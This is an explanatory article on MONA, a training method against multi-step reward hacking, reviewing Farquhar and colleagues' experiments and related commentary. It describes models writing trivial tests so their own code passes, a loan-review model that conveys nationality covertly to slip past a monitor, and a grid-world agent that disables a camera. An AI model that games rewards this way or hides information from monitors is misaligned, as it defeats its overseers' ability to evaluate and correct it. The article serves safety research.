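The score for a prose proof still depends on a grader. Kong and colleagues' trained verifier accepted GPT-5.5's proofs for 64.5% of the undergraduate problems and 48.9% of those at doctoral qualifying exam level. On the 94 held-out proofs, that verifier rejected about a fifth of the valid ones and accepted 15% of the invalid ones. If its error rates were the same on GPT-5.5's proofs, the model would actually have proved about 77% of the undergraduate problems. The verifier's error rates are probably lower on ordinary proofs, because the researchers chose the held-out proofs for being hard to judge.

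## Approving each action without rewarding its later effects (MONA)

A grader can score every round fairly and still reinforce a bad strategy, because an early action may look acceptable while setting up a later reward that the model doesn't deserve. ReVeal's model wrote tests for its own programs, but hidden tests determined the programs' reward in training. A developer without hidden tests might reward the programs for passing the model's own tests. The model could then get a high score in the second round simply by writing easy tests in the first.

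Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking, which they define as getting undeserved reward through at least two actions, none of which would be enough alone. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, comes from Google DeepMind and trains the model one action at a time, without rewarding an action's later effects. An overseer, which can be a person, a program or an LLM judge, considers those effects when approving each action.

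### Two training targets

For the action in round t, the two targets are

ordinary reinforcement learning: rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA: rₜ + approvalₜ

where rₜ is the reward for round t and γ is the discount factor. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing what the action leads to. SCoRe also gives each attempt only its own reward, but it puts nothing in place of the credit it removes. In MONA, the approval fills that gap.

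Suppose a model writes tests in round 1 and a program in round 2, and γ is 0.9. An overseer scores the tests, and the program's reward is the fraction of those tests it passes. Both targets include the overseer's score and leave out the hidden tests, so they differ only in how they treat the round 2 reward.

| Tests written in round 1 | Overseer's score | Own tests passed in round 2 | Hidden tests passed | Ordinary target | MONA target |
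|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 60% | 60% | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.34 | 0.8 |
| Easy | 0.5 | 100% | 10% | 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.40 | 0.5 |

MONA favours the thorough tests over the easy ones that ordinary training favours. For this to happen, the overseer only had to find the easy tests somewhat worse, without noticing the scheme. If it had given both kinds 0.8, MONA would have favoured neither, and if it had given the easy tests 0.9, MONA would have reinforced them, as ordinary training does.

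Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this using a diagram that shows which quantities affect others. Under MONA, the agent can benefit from influencing the present state, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. The incentive to impress the overseer therefore remains.

### Writing tests and then code

The first experiment closely resembles the example. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the program was the share of the tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so it was prompted to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

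Both methods used the same scores. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was writing trivial tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was higher than MONA's, but its programs did much worse on held-out tests. The pattern held over ten runs of each method. Scoring every round separately therefore did not prevent this behavior while later rewards still counted toward the first round.

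The settings strongly favored easy tests under ordinary training. Test quality had a weight of only 0.1, and each character of code reduced the reward by 0.002, so cutting 50 characters from the program was worth as much as writing perfect tests. A heavier weight on test quality might have reduced the hacking. MONA is less sensitive to this choice because it never trades off the two rewards when training the first action.

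In a podcast interview with David Lindner, a co-author of the paper, Filan (2025) asks why MONA didn't produce easy tests as well. An easy test can be correct, so a judge that scores only correctness shouldn't mark it down. Lindner replies that nothing in MONA pushes the model towards easy tests, and that the judge probably also had an unstated preference for more thorough ones. He considers this realistic, since a human reviewer would also find ten copies of one test odd. But the researchers never tried a judge that scored correctness alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much of MONA's success depended on that preference.

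### Reviewing loan applications

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers wanted decisions that ignored the applicant's nationality. They generated the applications so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model earned 1 for the rewarded decision and −1 for the other, so a model that used only cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the summary.

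With ordinary training, the model scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application and kept the rewarded decision the same. The model's score fell sharply, so its summaries must have conveyed nationality indirectly. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference. The researchers ran each method five times.

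The paper warns developers not to combine a monitor's penalty with ordinary multi-round training unless they can tolerate hidden reasoning. The experiment only partly supports this warning. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still conveyed nationality indirectly instead of mentioning it. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. If so, the reward for the final decision led the model to pass on the information covertly, and the penalty may have contributed little.

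To test whether the two rounds worked together, the researchers also gave the summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and compared its decisions with those of the trained model. With summaries from early in ordinary training, the untrained copy did almost as well, so the summaries were mostly exploiting habits the model had before training. Later in training, the trained model pulled ahead because it had learned to read its own summaries, and only this later strategy needed coordination between the rounds.

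MONA may also have done well partly because the applications were short. Its first-round score penalised mentions of nationality but did not reward useful summaries. Lindner tells Filan that the applications contained perhaps five to ten relevant facts and that the summaries had no length limit, so the model could repeat everything. He expects that longer documents and a limit on summary length would lower performance unless the overseer also scored usefulness.

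### Looking further ahead in a grid world

In the third environment, an agent has up to 50 moves to push boxes into a hole on a 4 × 4 grid. It earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want it to push in only one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can interfere with the camera and then earn a reward for a second box.

To compute approval, the researchers first trained a policy to do the task as intended. They then scored each move by this policy's expected reward after that move. The policy never takes advantage of a disabled camera, so disabling the camera earns no extra approval.

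They also varied the number of moves over which rewards counted, from 1 (MONA) to 50 (ordinary reinforcement learning). With accurate approval, the agent behaved as intended when it looked one move ahead and hacked when it looked far enough ahead. Adding random errors to the approval made the one-move agent less competent, so it had to look further ahead to complete the task. It could still succeed without hacking within a range that Lindner puts at about 5 to 15 moves.

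Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do anything useful, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval, so poor approval can evidently be less safe than none. When the hack was harder, because the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera instead of one, the researchers could extend the horizon further before hacking began.

A longer horizon doesn't always lead to more reward, though. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, in that order, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one move ahead chooses the first path, one that looks two ahead chooses the second (9 against −9), and one that looks three ahead chooses the first again. Farquhar and colleagues use an example of this kind to explain why they can't prove that a short horizon rules out long hacks. An agent may prepare for a hack because the preparation happens to look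 good in the short term, and may then be close enough to the reward to exploit it.

The researchers also started training from a neural-network policy that always hacked, and MONA changed it to the intended behaviour. MONA therefore works at least partly by changing the agent's incentives, not only by keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

### What the overseer has to foresee

The overseer must not score preparation for a hack above honest work, but it doesn't need to recognise the hack. It must also base its approval on the outcomes it predicts, not the ones it observes. Farquhar and colleagues rank possible sources of approval roughly from safest to least safe.

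| Source of approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Overseer predicts how the action would help them finish the task | Rejects plans they couldn't carry out |
| Overseer predicts how useful the action is if the model continues | Rejects plans they don't understand |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | May foresee a high reward without seeing that it is undeserved |
| Overseer finishes the task in a simulator, and the result counts | The model can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
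| The model finishes the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| The actual result | Amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning |

A test on the loan task supports the warning about the fourth source. A frozen model replaced the overseer and made a decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. The model in training soon learned to influence the frozen model's decisions, and nationality affected them again. Optimizing only one round ahead didn't prevent this, because the approval already included the later result.

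Sampled labels for process reward models and GiGPO's local advantages would break MONA's rule because both depend on what happened after the action.

Filan raises an objection from a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo. An overseer who approves of an action has usually imagined where it leads, and a bad plan can look good in imagination. Lindner accepts that the policy with the highest possible approval could still be a long-term hack. He replies that training is unlikely to find it, because the first moves towards such a plan usually look strange and score lower than ordinary work.

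Filan points out that MONA can fail when the overseer correctly predicts a high reward but doesn't see how the model will get it. For example, the model might hand the work to another program whose stated goal is sensible but whose methods nobody can predict. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward gives no credit for preparing it, and one who understands the whole scheme rejects it. Lindner thinks cases of partial foresight are less common than these two extremes, but he has no general method for designing an approval signal that avoids the problem.

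Random errors in the grid world are also a mild test. A human overseer is more likely to repeat the same mistake, and training can exploit a consistent mistake. Lindner agrees that systematic bias could be a bigger problem and says it is an open question whether such biases would favour actions that prepare for hacks.

### Good plans that look poor at first

MONA doesn't distinguish between undeserved rewards and deserved ones that the overseer failed to foresee. Suppose the second row of the first table described an unusual approach that passes every hidden test, but the overseer scored it 0.5 because it looks odd. The two targets would be the same as before, so MONA would now train the model against the better plan.

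Similarly, Kevin's third kernel was slow but led to a faster fourth. Under MONA, the third round would have earned a high reward only if the overseer had seen promise in the slow code.

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert observers at first took it for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. Filan, who follows computer Go, is less sure. He says commentators seemed to see the point once they had studied the move, and that looking about ten moves ahead often explains an odd opening. He proposes training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval to see how far it could surpass that amateur. Lindner likes the idea, but they discuss no results.

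The main reply to the worry about lost performance is that judging a plan is easier than inventing one. Lindner says he often recognises a good research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of himself. The paper also proves that MONA's expected reward is at least as high as an expert's if the approval for each action equals the reward the expert would go on to collect after it. The model can then choose the best next action on the assumption that the expert takes over afterwards.

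That proof concerns the measured reward, which may be faulty. A second proof shows that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval comes from the best possible policy. But when the measured reward has a loophole, the highest-scoring policy may exploit it, and approval based on that policy would teach the same hack. The grid-world experiment avoided this by using a policy trained on the intended goal. Developers of a real system may not have such a policy.

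MONA's drawback is easier to justify when nobody trusts the final score. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They expected MONA to matter when models can find strategies that people can't evaluate, or when developers can't tolerate even rare hidden failures.

### Hacking within a single round

MONA does not change the incentives within a round. In the programming experiment, the second round sometimes produced code that recognised the particular tests instead of solving the problem. The length penalty removed the incentive to do this, but MONA itself did not. When a task has only one round, as in Wang's experiments with fixed judges, MONA is the same as ordinary training.

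In *MONA*, a forum post with the paper's short title, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah still regard this as progress. They argue that a single action gives a model fewer ways to undermine its evaluation and less scope to do damage. This seems plausible if rounds are short, but it is an assumption that their experiments didn't test. A model that works for hours in one round could carry out a whole scheme. Lindner suggests making each round as long as possible without letting the model cause catastrophic harm or set up something that developers can't undo. For example, developers might assess an agent's approach after an hour of work instead of its result after a day.

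One reader of the post asks whether training would teach the agent to exploit the overseer with actions that look good but accomplish nothing. A respondent argues that a weak agent would at worst be inefficient, because an overseer that approves a wrong click can see the mistake in the history and approve a correction next. The respondent also suggests showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, which relaxes the rule against observing consequences.

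MONA may need to be relaxed somewhat. GPT-5.6 Sol's uneven ratings in Zhu and colleagues' experiment suggest that even a strong model can struggle to provide the foresight MONA requires.

### Learned overseers and the limits of the evidence

The grid world's approval came from a policy that could already do the task properly. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced that policy with an overseer that learned from examples. One small model predicted whether a move would be part of the intended behaviour, another predicted whether it would be part of the hack, and the approval was the difference between the two predictions. The first two rows of the table come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, not from new training runs.

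| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, accurate approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence about safety, because an agent that seldom completes the task has little chance to hack it. Heath acknowledges this and notes that training was short, at 1,536 environment steps compared with about a million in the original experiments. Most settings also had only one run. Longer training might make the agent competent or bring the hacking back.

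Heath's overseer also learned from examples that identified the hack, an advantage MONA is supposed to work without. A closer test of the original claim would use an overseer that had learned only to recognize useful work.

The tasks are small. The language-model experiments had two rounds each, and the researchers designed them so that hacking would appear and be easy to see. In an auction environment that they left out of the main results, though, agents with ordinary training tried colluding but never settled on it, so MONA had no lasting hack to prevent. Lindner told Filan in 2025 that the project had aimed for realistic demonstrations and hadn't achieved them. He would like to see MONA tested on an agent that developers are trying to make as good as possible, where researchers could measure both the lost performance and the prevented hacking.
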